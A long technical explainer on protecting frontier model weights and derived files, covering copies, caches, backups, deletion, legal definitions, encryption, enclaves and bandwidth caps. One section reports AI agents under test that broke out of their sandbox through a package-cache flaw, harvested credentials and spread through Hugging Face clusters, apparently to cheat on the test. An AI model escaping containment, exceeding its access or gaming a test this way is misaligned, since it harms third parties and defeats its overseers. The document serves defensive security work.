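API restrictions don't protect complete lists of scores that a thief finds in storage. At 16 bits per score, 10,240 lists would take up about 2 GB, as much as the matrix they reveal. A log of only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens reveals much less.

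Saved probabilities could be more useful for distillation. In principle, a thief with only a quantised copy could use them instead of the original model to restore the copy's lost quality. But complete lists of probabilities for the roughly 0.3 billion tokens that Xin and colleagues used for such a repair would take up 60 TB, 300 times the size of the running example's weights, and a thief who could copy that much data would do better to take the original model.

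## Copies, file caches and backups

A thief may not have to break into the developer's official storage to get the original model, because the same weight file usually exists in many other places. Engineers make some of these copies on purpose, while software makes others automatically to save time or guard against failures. The automatic copies may not appear on any list.

### Where copies come from

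In the running example, the training program saves a 200 GB weight file to a drive in the training machine at the end of training. It then uploads the file to a checkpoint store, which keeps a second copy in another region. If the developer saved a full training checkpoint, the optimiser state is there too. Engineers then pack the weights into a container image, a bundle of files and software that runs the same way on any suitable machine. Sites in several clouds download the image to serve customers. RAND notes that common uses of frontier models require them to be online nearly all the time, which limits how far a developer can isolate them.

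The numbers in this inventory are invented, but each kind of copy is ordinary.

| Place | Why the copy is there | Copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training machine's drive | The program saves the file there first | 1 |
| Checkpoint store | Two regions, in case one fails | 2 |
| Container image | Engineers prepare the model for deployment | 1 |
| Inference sites | Six sites in three clouds answer requests | 6 |
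| File caches | Each site keeps a copy close to its servers | 6 |
| Outside evaluator and customer | Each runs the model on its own machines | 2 |
| Researcher's workstation | Someone wanted to examine the weights | 1 |
| Workstation backup | Backup software copied the whole drive | 1 |

The total is 20 copies, or 4 TB, not counting the working copies in the memory of the AI chips that run the model.

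There is little public information about where developers keep their weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected developers to move towards keeping them only in data centres. She estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, while some were much further behind. RAND's SL2 requires developers to store weights only on servers, so a developer with weights on laptops would not meet it. Thiergart co-leads a task force on SL5 security, but she was giving an informal assessment, and practice may have changed since May 2025.

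### The LLaMA leak

Copies held by outsiders are the hardest to control. In February 2023, Meta began offering its LLaMA family of language models to researchers, whom it said it would approve case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March, about a week after Meta started taking requests, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. People who download a torrent normally also send pieces of it to others, so every new copy can become another source.

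*Runaway LLaMA* describes the post as a link to the entire package, which included models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the four would take up about 236 GB, slightly more than the running example. That was small enough for the files to spread quickly, and some 4chan users soon claimed to be running LLaMA on their own computers. Two US senators wrote to Meta that its vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal, according to a summary of their letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

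Stricter vetting would have helped, but the number of recipients also matters. If a developer gave a model to 500 people and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. RAND points out that securing particular copies has no value once a model is public, and the same is true after a leak like this one.

### What an identical copy adds

A second identical copy of the weights gives a thief another place to try to steal them, but it has no additional value to a thief who already has them.

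Let p₁ to pₙ be the chances that someone steals each of n copies within a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one copy stays safe, so their product is the chance that all of them do. If each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen during the year, a developer with 20 copies has an 18.2% chance of having at least one stolen. With 10 copies, the chance is 9.6%.

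Real copies are rarely equally safe. Suppose that 19 of the 20 copies have a risk of 0.1% each, while the one on the researcher's workstation has a risk of 5%. The total risk is then 6.8%. Deleting ten of the well-guarded copies would reduce it only to 5.9%, but deleting the workstation copy would reduce it to 1.9%. A developer with limited time should therefore look for the least secure copy before reducing the number of copies.

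There are no public data for estimating these chances for a frontier developer, so the formula is much more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting a theft.

### Shared credentials and shared software

The risks to different copies are usually linked. One administrator's password may open several stores, and many servers may run the same flawed program.

Sharing can have a surprising effect on the total. If a single password opened all 20 stores, and stealing it were the only way in, a 1% chance of losing the password would mean a 1% chance of losing the model, compared with 18.2% for independent risks. But a shared password normally adds to the separate risks at each site instead of replacing them. If c is the yearly chance of a failure that exposes every copy, then

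chance of losing at least one copy = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − p)ⁿ

With c at 2% and p at 1%, the chance is 19.8% for 20 copies, 11.4% for 10 and 3.0% for one. Deleting copies cannot bring the chance below 2%, so at some point the developer gains more by fixing the shared weakness.

Shared access is more serious when the files are different. Suppose a thief needs both a private base model and an adapter, and has a 1% chance of stealing each in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of getting both that year is 0.01%. If the only way to reach either file is with the same password, the chance is 1%, a hundred times as high. Storing the files in separate places adds little protection if the same people and programs can read both.

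### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got into a machine that processes datasets, collected credentials for cloud services and computer clusters, and used them to move into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI wrote in an August technical report that the agents ran code on 41 dataset-processing machines and gained full control of at least one production machine (reported in Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

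Hugging Face stores private models for its customers as well as public ones, so it matters whether the agents reached any. The company's first disclosure, on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, but this doesn't rule out copying of private ones, since copying a file leaves it unchanged.

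Hugging Face later published a more detailed timeline that reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruder. Its summary appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to the summary, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and they affected no other customer-facing models or datasets. Avcioglu's account of OpenAI's report adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. None of these accounts reports access to private model files.

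Hugging Face believes the entire intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. The agents therefore had little reason to look for other companies' models, so the outcome is only weak evidence that a thief with the same access could not have taken any.

### Replicas, file caches and backups

Identical copies can have different purposes, and these affect how long they last and whether anyone is likely to notice a theft.

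| Copy | Purpose | Typical lifetime | Who watches it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replica | Answers requests or takes over when another copy fails | As long as the model is in service | The team that runs the service |
| File cache | Saves a slow download | Until the software needs the space or someone clears it | Often nobody in particular |
| Backup | Restores a file after a mistake, failure or attack | Months or years | Backup administrators, who rarely need to open it |

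A replica usually changes when the original does. If an engineer deletes the original by mistake, the system may delete the replicas within seconds, which is why replicas aren't a substitute for backups. A backup is meant to survive that mistake, so it also survives many deliberate deletions.

File caches are easy to overlook because software creates them automatically. When a new server starts, it downloads the 200 GB of weights only if it can't load them from a cache on a nearby drive. The cached file may remain after the developer has moved the site to a newer model. An access log at the central store would show one download, although many servers could have read the cached copy since.

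The software that manages a cache can also give an intruder a route to other systems. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a program that fetched the packages and kept copies. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get online. There is no suggestion that the cache held weights. Artifactory was useful to the agents because it was connected to both the isolated environment and the outside.

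### Microsoft's exposed backups

Backups can end up far from the files they were meant to protect. On 20 July 2020, Microsoft researchers published a link on the code-sharing website GitHub for downloading some openly released image-recognition models. The link contained an access token, a piece of text that works like a password. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the token gave access to the whole storage account, not just those models. The account held another 38 TB of private data, as much as 190 copies of the running example's weights.

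The private data included backups of two employees' workstations. These contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Wiz, a security company, found the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the token two days later. The token had been public for almost three years, and in 2021 someone had extended its expiry date to 2051.

Microsoft (2023) said that the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Neither company reported finding private model weights in the account. However, if a researcher at another company kept weights on a workstation, as Thiergart described, a similar mistake with its backup could expose them along with the credentials for other stores.

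The token also allowed visitors to change and delete files. Wiz points out that an attacker could have put malicious code into the models Microsoft offered for download. Someone who can write to a store of replicas could get malicious code onto a developer's own servers in the same way.

Microsoft routinely scanned its public code for such links and had found this one, but wrongly marked it as a false alarm. The storage account would also have appeared private to anyone who inspected it. According to Wiz, users created tokens of this type on their own computers, so the cloud service kept no record of them, and their use appeared in logs only if the owner had switched logging on. Microsoft recommends that such links cover as few files as possible and expire within an hour. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders, so that a link that grants too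 much access can expose only material meant for them.

### Memory that chips do not clear

Copies in memory normally disappear when a program finishes, but some chips leave part of the data behind. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits described this flaw in graphics chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips have a small, fast memory for intermediate results. The affected chips didn't clear it between programs, so one program could read what another had left there.

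The researchers ran a 7-billion-parameter language model on an AMD chip and used a second program to collect the data it left behind. Each question exposed about 181 MB in total, enough to reconstruct the model's answer accurately. As with a stolen KV cache, turning the data into text required the model's weights, which were public in this case.

The experiment recovered only a conversation, but weights pass through the same memory while a model runs. To steal them, an attacker would need to run a program on the same chip and piece the weights together from many small fragments. The researchers also did not find the flaw in NVIDIA chips, which many AI data centres use. For a frontier developer, LeftoverLocals is therefore mainly a reason to check that shared chips clear their memory between customers. Copies on drives are a much easier target for someone who wants the whole model.

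### Why deleted files remain

When a file is deleted, the operating system usually only removes the entry that records where the file is and marks the space as free. The weights stay on the drive until other data overwrite them, and special software can often recover them before then.

Overwriting a file to erase it works well on magnetic drives but is less reliable on solid-state drives. A solid-state drive spreads wear evenly by writing new data to fresh memory cells, so overwriting a file may leave the old version in cells that the operating system can no longer reach. The drive clears those cells later, at a time the operating system does not control.

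Other copies remain because the storage system is working as intended. Many cloud services keep deleted files for a recovery period, or keep earlier versions when someone changes a file. Backups remain until they expire. Container images are built in layers, each recording changes to the ones below. If an engineer adds the weights in one layer and deletes them in the next, the file no longer appears in the running container, but anyone with the image can still extract it from the lower layer.

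In the running example, a developer that retired the model and deleted it from the checkpoint store might remove two copies and leave 18. It would have to clear the six inference sites and their caches separately. It would also have to ask the evaluator and the customer to delete their copies, and could not easily check that they had.

### Erasing a file by destroying its key

The developer can avoid much of this work by encrypting the weights from the start and later destroying the key, which is typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long. The US standards agency NIST calls this cryptographic erase in its guidelines on clearing storage media. Without the key, nobody can feasibly decrypt any encrypted copy of the 200 GB file, including forgotten backups, data left in solid-state drives, and even a copy that a thief has already taken, if the thief doesn't have the key.

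A developer can erase encrypted weights by deleting the key, but only if every copy of the key is gone. Companies back up their keys because losing one by accident would make the data unreadable, so the developer has to find and delete those backups. The method also needs a separate key for each model version. If one key protects every checkpoint from a training run, the developer can't erase one checkpoint this way and keep the rest.

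Decrypted copies are a bigger problem because destroying the encryption key leaves them readable. A server has to decrypt the weights before an ordinary AI chip can calculate with them, and it may write the decrypted file to a cache. A researcher may also have saved an unencrypted copy for an experiment.

A thief who takes an encrypted copy of the weights also needs the key. A limit on output rate that delays the 200 GB file for days would let a 32-byte key through instantly. Encryption adds a lot of protection if the key is in a different system with different administrators, but very little if the same login opens both the encrypted file and the key.

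### Keeping retired models

Developers have good reasons to keep old weights. They may need to return to an earlier model if a new one turns out to be faulty. Auditors or courts may want to know how a model behaved at the time of an incident, and researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model involved, but did not say it had deleted it. Outside researchers were helping to assess how the models had behaved at the time, and keeping the weights makes further tests possible.

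In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the value of research on past models, some users' attachment to particular models, and the more speculative possibility that models have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Keeping the weights means the company could run a retired model again.

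Keeping copies of a model's weights for longer gives thieves more time to steal them. If each copy has an independent 1% risk of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft is 18.2% whether the developer keeps one copy for 20 years or 20 copies for one year. A retired model also tends to receive less attention, and the people who knew where its copies were may have left.

An old model usually becomes less valuable to a thief as better ones become openly available, which partly offsets the longer exposure. But the model that leaked from a Mistral customer in 2024 was old and still attracted a lot of interest. Some information in old weights, such as personal data that the developer has removed from newer versions, doesn't go out of date. A promise to preserve every released model can therefore conflict with a request to delete such data.

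A developer can preserve a model without keeping it ready for use. It could delete the copies at inference sites, in caches and on workstations, and keep two encrypted copies in separate places. If each copy had a 1% chance of accidental loss per year and the losses were independent, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.01%. At the earlier theft risk of 1% per copy, the yearly chance of a theft would be 2.0%, compared with 18.2% for the 20 copies that existed while the model was in service. Erasing one of the two copies would halve the theft risk, but would raise the yearly chance of losing the model permanently from 0.01% to 1%.

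## Which of these files standards and laws cover

A developer that stores a retired model's weights may have a legal duty to protect them, depending on how the law defines what must be protected. Laws and voluntary standards define this quite differently.

### The SL5 draft's critical assets

The draft SL5 standard has the broadest scope. Its critical assets include "covered models", research, software, inputs and outputs. A covered model is a frontier model that passes a capability threshold chosen by the organisation adopting the standard. Thiergart and colleagues include inputs because someone could use them to poison a model or plant a backdoor, and outputs because someone could use them to distil or reverse-engineer the model. The draft doesn't name optimiser state, adapters, quantised copies, caches or backups.

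The strictest controls apply only in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated parts of an already isolated network. Training, fine-tuning and inference on covered models take place there, while research experiments and lower-risk models run outside. The rules for buildings use another term, "SL5-protected information", for covered models and secrets.

Because the enclaves protect files by location, they also cover some that the definitions leave out. A training program in an enclave writes its optimiser state there, and a server in an enclave keeps its KV cache there, so the limit on outgoing data applies to both. The definitions still matter when someone wants to move a file out of an enclave. An engineer could argue that an adapter isn't a covered model because it does nothing on its own, and ask to store it in the wider network.

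The draft is only version 0.1 and focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Later versions may cover caches and backups explicitly.

### RAND's report on algorithmic insights

RAND's 2024 report covered weights, while its 2026 follow-up covers algorithmic insights, which RAND defines as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems. That definition would include a more efficient training method or a better way to quantise a model, but not weights or raw datasets.

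RAND treats know-how separately because a developer can't keep it all on a few servers, as it can with weights. Some of the most valuable insights are also very small. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak in a casual conversation at a party.

Unlike stolen weights, a stolen training method doesn't give the thief a model to run. But a thief with the necessary chips, data and engineers could use the method to improve every model it trains afterwards.

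The report lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the 2024 report. Most of the six new ones involve watching or talking to people, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an expert into conversation, or learning from former employees. In a more technical one, an attacker poisons training data so that the finished model leaks insights.

RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as before. Higher levels require the developer to divide its research more strictly. At ISL2, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with their own access lists, and ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

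A developer must first meet a suitable level for its weights and then add the measures for insights. The two levels can differ. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 but its insights only at level 2, because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights.

Adapters are hard to classify under either report. An adapter consists of weights, so the 2026 definition excludes it, but the 2024 argument that weights are bulky hardly applies to a 105 MB file. Full training checkpoints are also hard to classify, because they contain weights along with the configuration and learning-rate schedule, which are part of the developer's know-how.

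### The California and New York laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A note in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of New York's RAISE Act. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

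Both laws define a model weight in the same words. The California text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model" that changes during training and plays a part in turning inputs into outputs.

Both laws also impose much the same duty on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Neither law sets a minimum level of security. However, the amending bill on the New York State Senate website allows penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for each later one.

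A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. At six operations per weight per token, the 100-billion-parameter model in the running example would have to train on

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 100 billion) ≈ 167 trillion tokens

This is about 20 times the 8.3 trillion tokens in the *Reuse, Don't Retrain* study. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the total, but a model of this size could easily fall outside both laws, however capable it was. Suppose, though, that its developer used enough computing power to cross the threshold.

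Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer could have its entire model family stolen and not have to report it under this clause. The original RAISE Act was broader. According to a comparison published by JD Supra, it required developers to disclose unauthorised access to weights, or their release, because these events increased the risk of critical harm. The change matters because a thief may need months to retrain a stolen model before doing any damage with it.

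### What "unreleased" means

Neither law defines "unreleased", so it is unclear whether a company that offers a model through an API, but never publishes its weights, still has to explain how it secures them. It does if "unreleased" describes the weights, but if the word describes the model, the duty ended when the company launched the service.

The first reading is more convincing. Both laws define "model weight" as a single term, so "unreleased" most naturally applies to the whole term, and they use a different word, "deploy", for making a model available to others. The second reading would also end the duty just as the developer copied the weights to more servers. It has some support, because developers must also publish each frontier model's "release date", even if customers can use the model only through an API.

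A private version of a released model is a harder case. A developer might publish the finished assistant's weights but keep three others private: the base model, a version trained not to refuse, and an older version that contains hazardous biology. Those three sets of weights have never been published, so they all seem to be unreleased. Only a small amount of training separates them from the public model, but that doesn't exempt them, because the laws count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning.

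The developer could reasonably argue that guarding the no-refusal version achieves little because a nearly identical model is already public. That argument is weak for the older version if the developer used exact unlearning to remove the biology before release. The laws treat both files alike because the test is whether the developer has released the weights, regardless of what a thief would gain from them.

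The opposite problem arises when someone can calculate unreleased weights from released ones. If a developer published several models, each made by merging a low-rank adapter into the same private base model, an outsider might recover the base model's weights from them, as Horwitz and colleagues did. The outsider would have obtained those weights without anyone breaking in or transferring the file. A framework that describes only how the developer guards the base file would miss this risk.

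### The EU code, the US export rule and company policies

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also refers to unreleased model parameters in its chapter on safety and security. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to protect a model until they publish its parameters or securely delete them, so the commitment extends to retired models and backups. They also agree to keep a register of the devices and locations where they store parameters.

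The code exempts a model if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense if the concern is what a thief could do with the model's abilities, but less so for an old model that has memorised personal data.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring companies to get a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, which it defined by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In May, days before most companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

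Company policies matter more than they used to, because the California law already requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and the New York law soon will. In 2025, the leading companies' policies concentrated on weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, first applied to Claude Opus 4 that May, was meant to make weights harder to steal. Google DeepMind recommended RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger security controls for models that reached its "High" capability level.

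A developer can later narrow its framework, but both laws require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders may still not learn exactly which files the framework covers, because developers can redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Developers that do so must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

### Coverage of each file

The table applies the definitions to seven files from the running example. For the state laws, "covered" means that the developer must describe in its framework how it secures the file. The table assumes that the main model crosses the computing threshold and that the developer hasn't published any of the weights.

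| File | SL5 draft | RAND on insights | California and New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimiser state (the averages alone) | Arguably covered | Arguably covered | Not covered |
| Base model | Clearly covered | Not covered | Clearly covered |
| Adapter | Arguably covered | Not covered | Arguably covered |
| 4-bit quantised copy | Clearly covered | Not covered | Arguably covered |
| Distilled student (10 billion parameters) | Arguably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
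| KV cache | Arguably covered | Arguably covered | Not covered |
| Backup of the weights | Clearly covered | Not covered | Clearly covered |

The two averages in Adam's optimiser state change during training but don't help turn inputs into outputs, so they meet only half of the state-law definition. A full checkpoint is covered because it also contains weights. The SL5 draft would cover the averages only if they counted as research that helps an adversary develop comparable capabilities, which is hard to argue because a thief can easily rebuild them. RAND's definition might apply if the developer had invented a new optimiser, since the saved state would reveal part of how it works.

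**Adapter.** The numbers in an adapter result from training and affect the model's answers. The word "in" makes coverage uncertain, because a separately stored adapter is arguably not *in* a frontier model until someone loads it. A court could still reasonably treat it as part of the model it was made for. The SL5 draft raises a similar question, since an adapter passes no capability threshold by itself. A company that trains an adapter on someone else's public model is a frontier developer under either law only if it has used enough computing power itself. Otherwise, neither law protects its most valuable file.

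A court would probably treat an ordinary 4-bit **quantised copy** as model weights, even though its numbers come from rounding the trained weights rather than directly from training. Otherwise, a developer could escape its duty by converting a file. Under the SL5 draft, a 4-bit copy with nearly all of the original's abilities should meet the same threshold as the original. A copy compressed to about one bit per parameter might fail a capability test until a thief repaired it, so a developer shouldn't test each compressed file separately.

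**Distilled student.** A 10-billion-parameter student would need about 1,670 trillion tokens of training to cross the states' threshold. The teacher's training probably doesn't count towards that threshold, because the student is a new model rather than a modified version of the teacher. The SL5 draft covers the student as a model only if it passes the organisation's capability threshold. RAND counts distillation techniques as insights, but not the models they produce.

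The state laws don't cover a KV cache, because training doesn't adjust the keys and values in it. The SL5 draft probably does, because a cache is a numerical form of inputs and outputs. The draft protects inputs and outputs to prevent poisoning and distillation, and user privacy isn't among its stated reasons. If a researcher asks an internal assistant for help with a secret training method, the cache contains an insight, and ISL3 in RAND's report includes protection for the memory of systems that hold insights.

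A backup contains the same numbers as the original weights, so the SL5 draft and the state laws cover it equally well. Both state laws also mention the storage of a frontier model in their definition of catastrophic risk. RAND's 2026 report doesn't cover a backup of weights, but it would cover a workstation backup that included research notes or training code.

### Narrow and broad definitions

A narrow definition is easier to follow and enforce because developers and inspectors can usually tell whether a file contains model weights. This matters when a mistake can cost millions of dollars. California favours such definitions. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, with a preference for simple tests that outsiders can verify. But the department is not required to review the definition of "model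 weight", so the problems with adapters and quantised copies may not come up.

Protecting more files also takes more time and money. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the damage to productivity and collaboration. A company that applied those measures to every short-lived cache might have fewer resources for the files that matter most.

The SL5 draft avoids many gaps by including research and software that "could enable adversaries to develop comparable capabilities". But that description could fit almost everything a research team produces, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about a particular file. Such broad wording is tolerable in a voluntary standard, which an organisation can adapt to its own work, but it would be a poor basis for a fine.

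A law could instead keep the term "model weights" and add any stored data from which someone could recover most of those weights for a small fraction of the cost of training. This would make clear that the law covers quantised copies. It would also cover groups of files, such as several merged models that together reveal their base. It would leave out KV caches, which are better suited to privacy law because they mainly expose users.

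The weakness of this approach is that recovery gets easier as researchers find new methods, so a file that hasn't changed could become protected later. Developers would have to keep checking their files. The California law already requires them to review their frameworks at least once a year, and they could update the list of protected files at the same time.

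## Protecting the whole family

### Inventory and inherited protection

The first step in protecting the family is to make an inventory of every file in it, because a developer can't guard files it has forgotten. The inventory is the asset graph written as a list. It records each file's size, location, readers and deletion date, the files it came from, and any files a thief could recover from it.

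Keeping a list of every copy mostly takes staff time. A training or conversion program can add an entry whenever it saves a file, with almost no extra effort, but staff have to find old unlabelled copies by comparing hashes and weights. Monitoring outgoing traffic also helps. In its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic calls its limits on outgoing data a "forcing function" for understanding how data left its internal systems. The list also needs protection, because a thief could use it to find the copy that is easiest to reach.

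A safe default for derived files that nobody has assessed is to give them the same protection as their most sensitive source until someone shows that they are harmless. Quantised copies, adapters, distilled students and backups would all start at the protection level of the model they came from. Without this rule, an engineer could convert a 200 GB model from the strictest storage to 4 bits and save the copy, which keeps nearly all the model's abilities, in an ordinary folder.

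Before lowering a file's protection level, a reviewer should ask what a thief could do with the file and anything else the thief might already have. A distilled model that can only sort emails might qualify for a lower level, but an adapter for a private base model would not if the base model might have leaked.

The rule is somewhat inconvenient, because it overprotects many files at first and requires reviewers with the authority to release them. It also needs an exception, because every answer to a customer derives from the weights and a literal reading would stop the developer from serving anyone. The developer can exempt ordinary answers but keep the rule for stored collections of them, especially complete lists of token scores.

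### Fewer copies and set lifetimes

With an inventory, the developer can delete copies and give the remaining files an expiry date. This is useful for every file in the family, and most of all for training checkpoints. If the developer in the running example saved a full checkpoint every hour for 60 days, the 1,440 checkpoints would take up about 2,000 TB. Keeping the three latest in full and only the 16-bit weights from one checkpoint a week would reduce this to about 6 TB. The developer could then resume training exactly from only the three latest checkpoints, but it could still continue training from the weekly weights and rebuild the optimiser's averages.

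Deployment creates another copy to delete. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, recommends that a developer destroy the unencrypted weights once it has prepared an encrypted version for its servers. A leftover unencrypted copy would be an easier target than the encrypted one. The drawback is that engineers then have to go through the protected system whenever they need the model.

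### Separating files that are dangerous together

Some pairs of files deserve separate keys and separate lists of readers, even if each file seems fairly safe on its own.

| Files | What a thief gets from them together | How to keep them apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private base and adapter | The specialised model | Different keys, which only the serving program can use together |
| Merged model and adapter | The base model | Delete the adapter after merging, or restrict it to people who can already read the base |
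| Several merged models | The base model and every adapter | Give each team access only to the version it works on |
| Models from before and after unlearning | More of the deleted text | Delete the older model or keep its key offline |
| Weights and KV caches | Users' conversations | Don't let weight administrators read caches |

Two keys provide little separation if one account controls both. Developers commonly use a key management service (KMS), which stores keys and uses them for approved programs without handing them out. A thief then needs permission from the service instead of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an intruder who takes over the developer's main cloud account could grant that permission with a simple policy change. A KMS on the developer's own hardware removes this route, but the developer has to build it securely and protect its connection to the cloud.

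They also suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This would suit a retired model or a version saved before unlearning, because few people need it and a delay of a few hours does little harm. This arrangement would be awkward for a busy service that starts new servers throughout the day.

Keeping the base model and its adapters apart works for stored files, but a server that answers requests with an adapter needs both at the same time, so an intruder on that server could reach both.

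### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect weights while they are in use, because an AI chip normally needs the decrypted numbers for its calculations. Some techniques calculate directly on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for large models. Confidential computing is the practical alternative. It decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor whose memory even the server's operating system can't read.

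In their design, the encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage. When the TEE starts, the hardware calculates hashes of the program inside it and signs a statement containing the hashes and a temporary public key. The KMS checks that the program is an approved one, uses the temporary key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights, and sends the encrypted key back. Only that TEE can then decrypt the weights. A server administrator sees only encrypted data.

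The same program can load different models, so one audit of it could cover the base model, its quantised copies and its adapters. If users also encrypt their prompts for the TEE, the method protects conversations and KV caches while they stay inside it. But all of this protection depends on the approved program being trustworthy. An intruder who tampered with the tools that build it could add code that leaks the decrypted weights, so the developer and the cloud provider should each be able to rebuild the program and get an identical file.

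AI chips make this harder because they are separate from the main processor. According to elsiejang1's blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, extending the protection to graphics chips became possible only in 2023. NVIDIA's H100 supports it directly. A provider can also attach an ordinary AI chip to a TEE on the main processor, but data then travel to the chip unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this approach as not airtight.

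In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found several gaps between commercial chips and SL5's requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a TEE in the main processor to isolate memory and check code, whereas SL5 requires the AI chip to do both itself. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. And current systems can't stop someone from combining approved operations in a way that leaks data. In Ascend-CC, a research design, the chip checks that operations run in an approved order. Another option is to allow only a few large operations that the developer has checked in advance, which avoids waiting for chip makers but makes the software harder to write.

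The draft also requires encryption on the links between chips. This would matter for the running example, whose 16-bit weights need three 80 GB chips. Developers can't add such features to finished chips, so they have to ask manufacturers for them years ahead. Until enough suitable chips are available, a model may also run on less secure ones, and it is then only as secure as the least secure chip in use.

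Confidential inference leaves much of the model family unprotected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only the running model in their paper, and they warn that insecure backups may defeat the scheme. Checkpoints and optimiser state need protection during training, either from a TEE large enough to train in or from tightly controlled training servers whose unencrypted files the developer destroys afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic present a reference design and don't report that Anthropic uses confidential inference to serve Claude.

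### Enclaves and two-person approval

The SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves protect every file stored inside them. Only tested and signed code can run there, and engineers can't write and run code interactively. Each enclave occupies a single building, with no direct network link to other enclaves. The enclaves require new buildings and shielded equipment, and they make work much slower.

Two-person approval controls who can reach those files. Thiergart and colleagues require it for operations on weights, and at least one of the two people must be a specially vetted custodian. The system can enforce this rule by splitting a key between them. By May 2025, Anthropic was using a less demanding version. According to its report, an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

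Requiring two people to approve each request makes one hacked account or one dishonest employee much less dangerous. It doesn't stop two people who work together, so the US standard behind the SL5 draft advises developers to consider rotating the approvers. An approver with dozens of requests may also start approving them without reading them.

If 200 researchers each made two requests a day, and each request took ten minutes of the researcher's time and five of the approver's, the company would spend 100 hours a day on approvals, the work of more than 12 full-time employees. Longer-lasting permissions would reduce the burden but give an intruder more time to misuse each one.

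### How long a bandwidth cap holds each file

Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to cap how much data leaves a Weight Enclave per second, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices a theft. They assume that covered models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and say that a developer for whom this isn't true needs other controls.

Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary in 2025. They rely partly on detection, because security systems can block traffic when the volume looks unusual. Anthropic expected to eventually lower the limits until a thief would find it very difficult to copy a model before being noticed. In its full report, Anthropic says it may later have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

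The SL5 draft leaves the size of the cap open. Suppose the developer of the running example wants the 200 GB of 16-bit weights to take a year to copy:

200 billion bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6,300 bytes per second, or 6.3 kB/s

The table applies this cap to other files. It assumes that the thief gets the whole capacity and, for illustration, that the developer has a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day.

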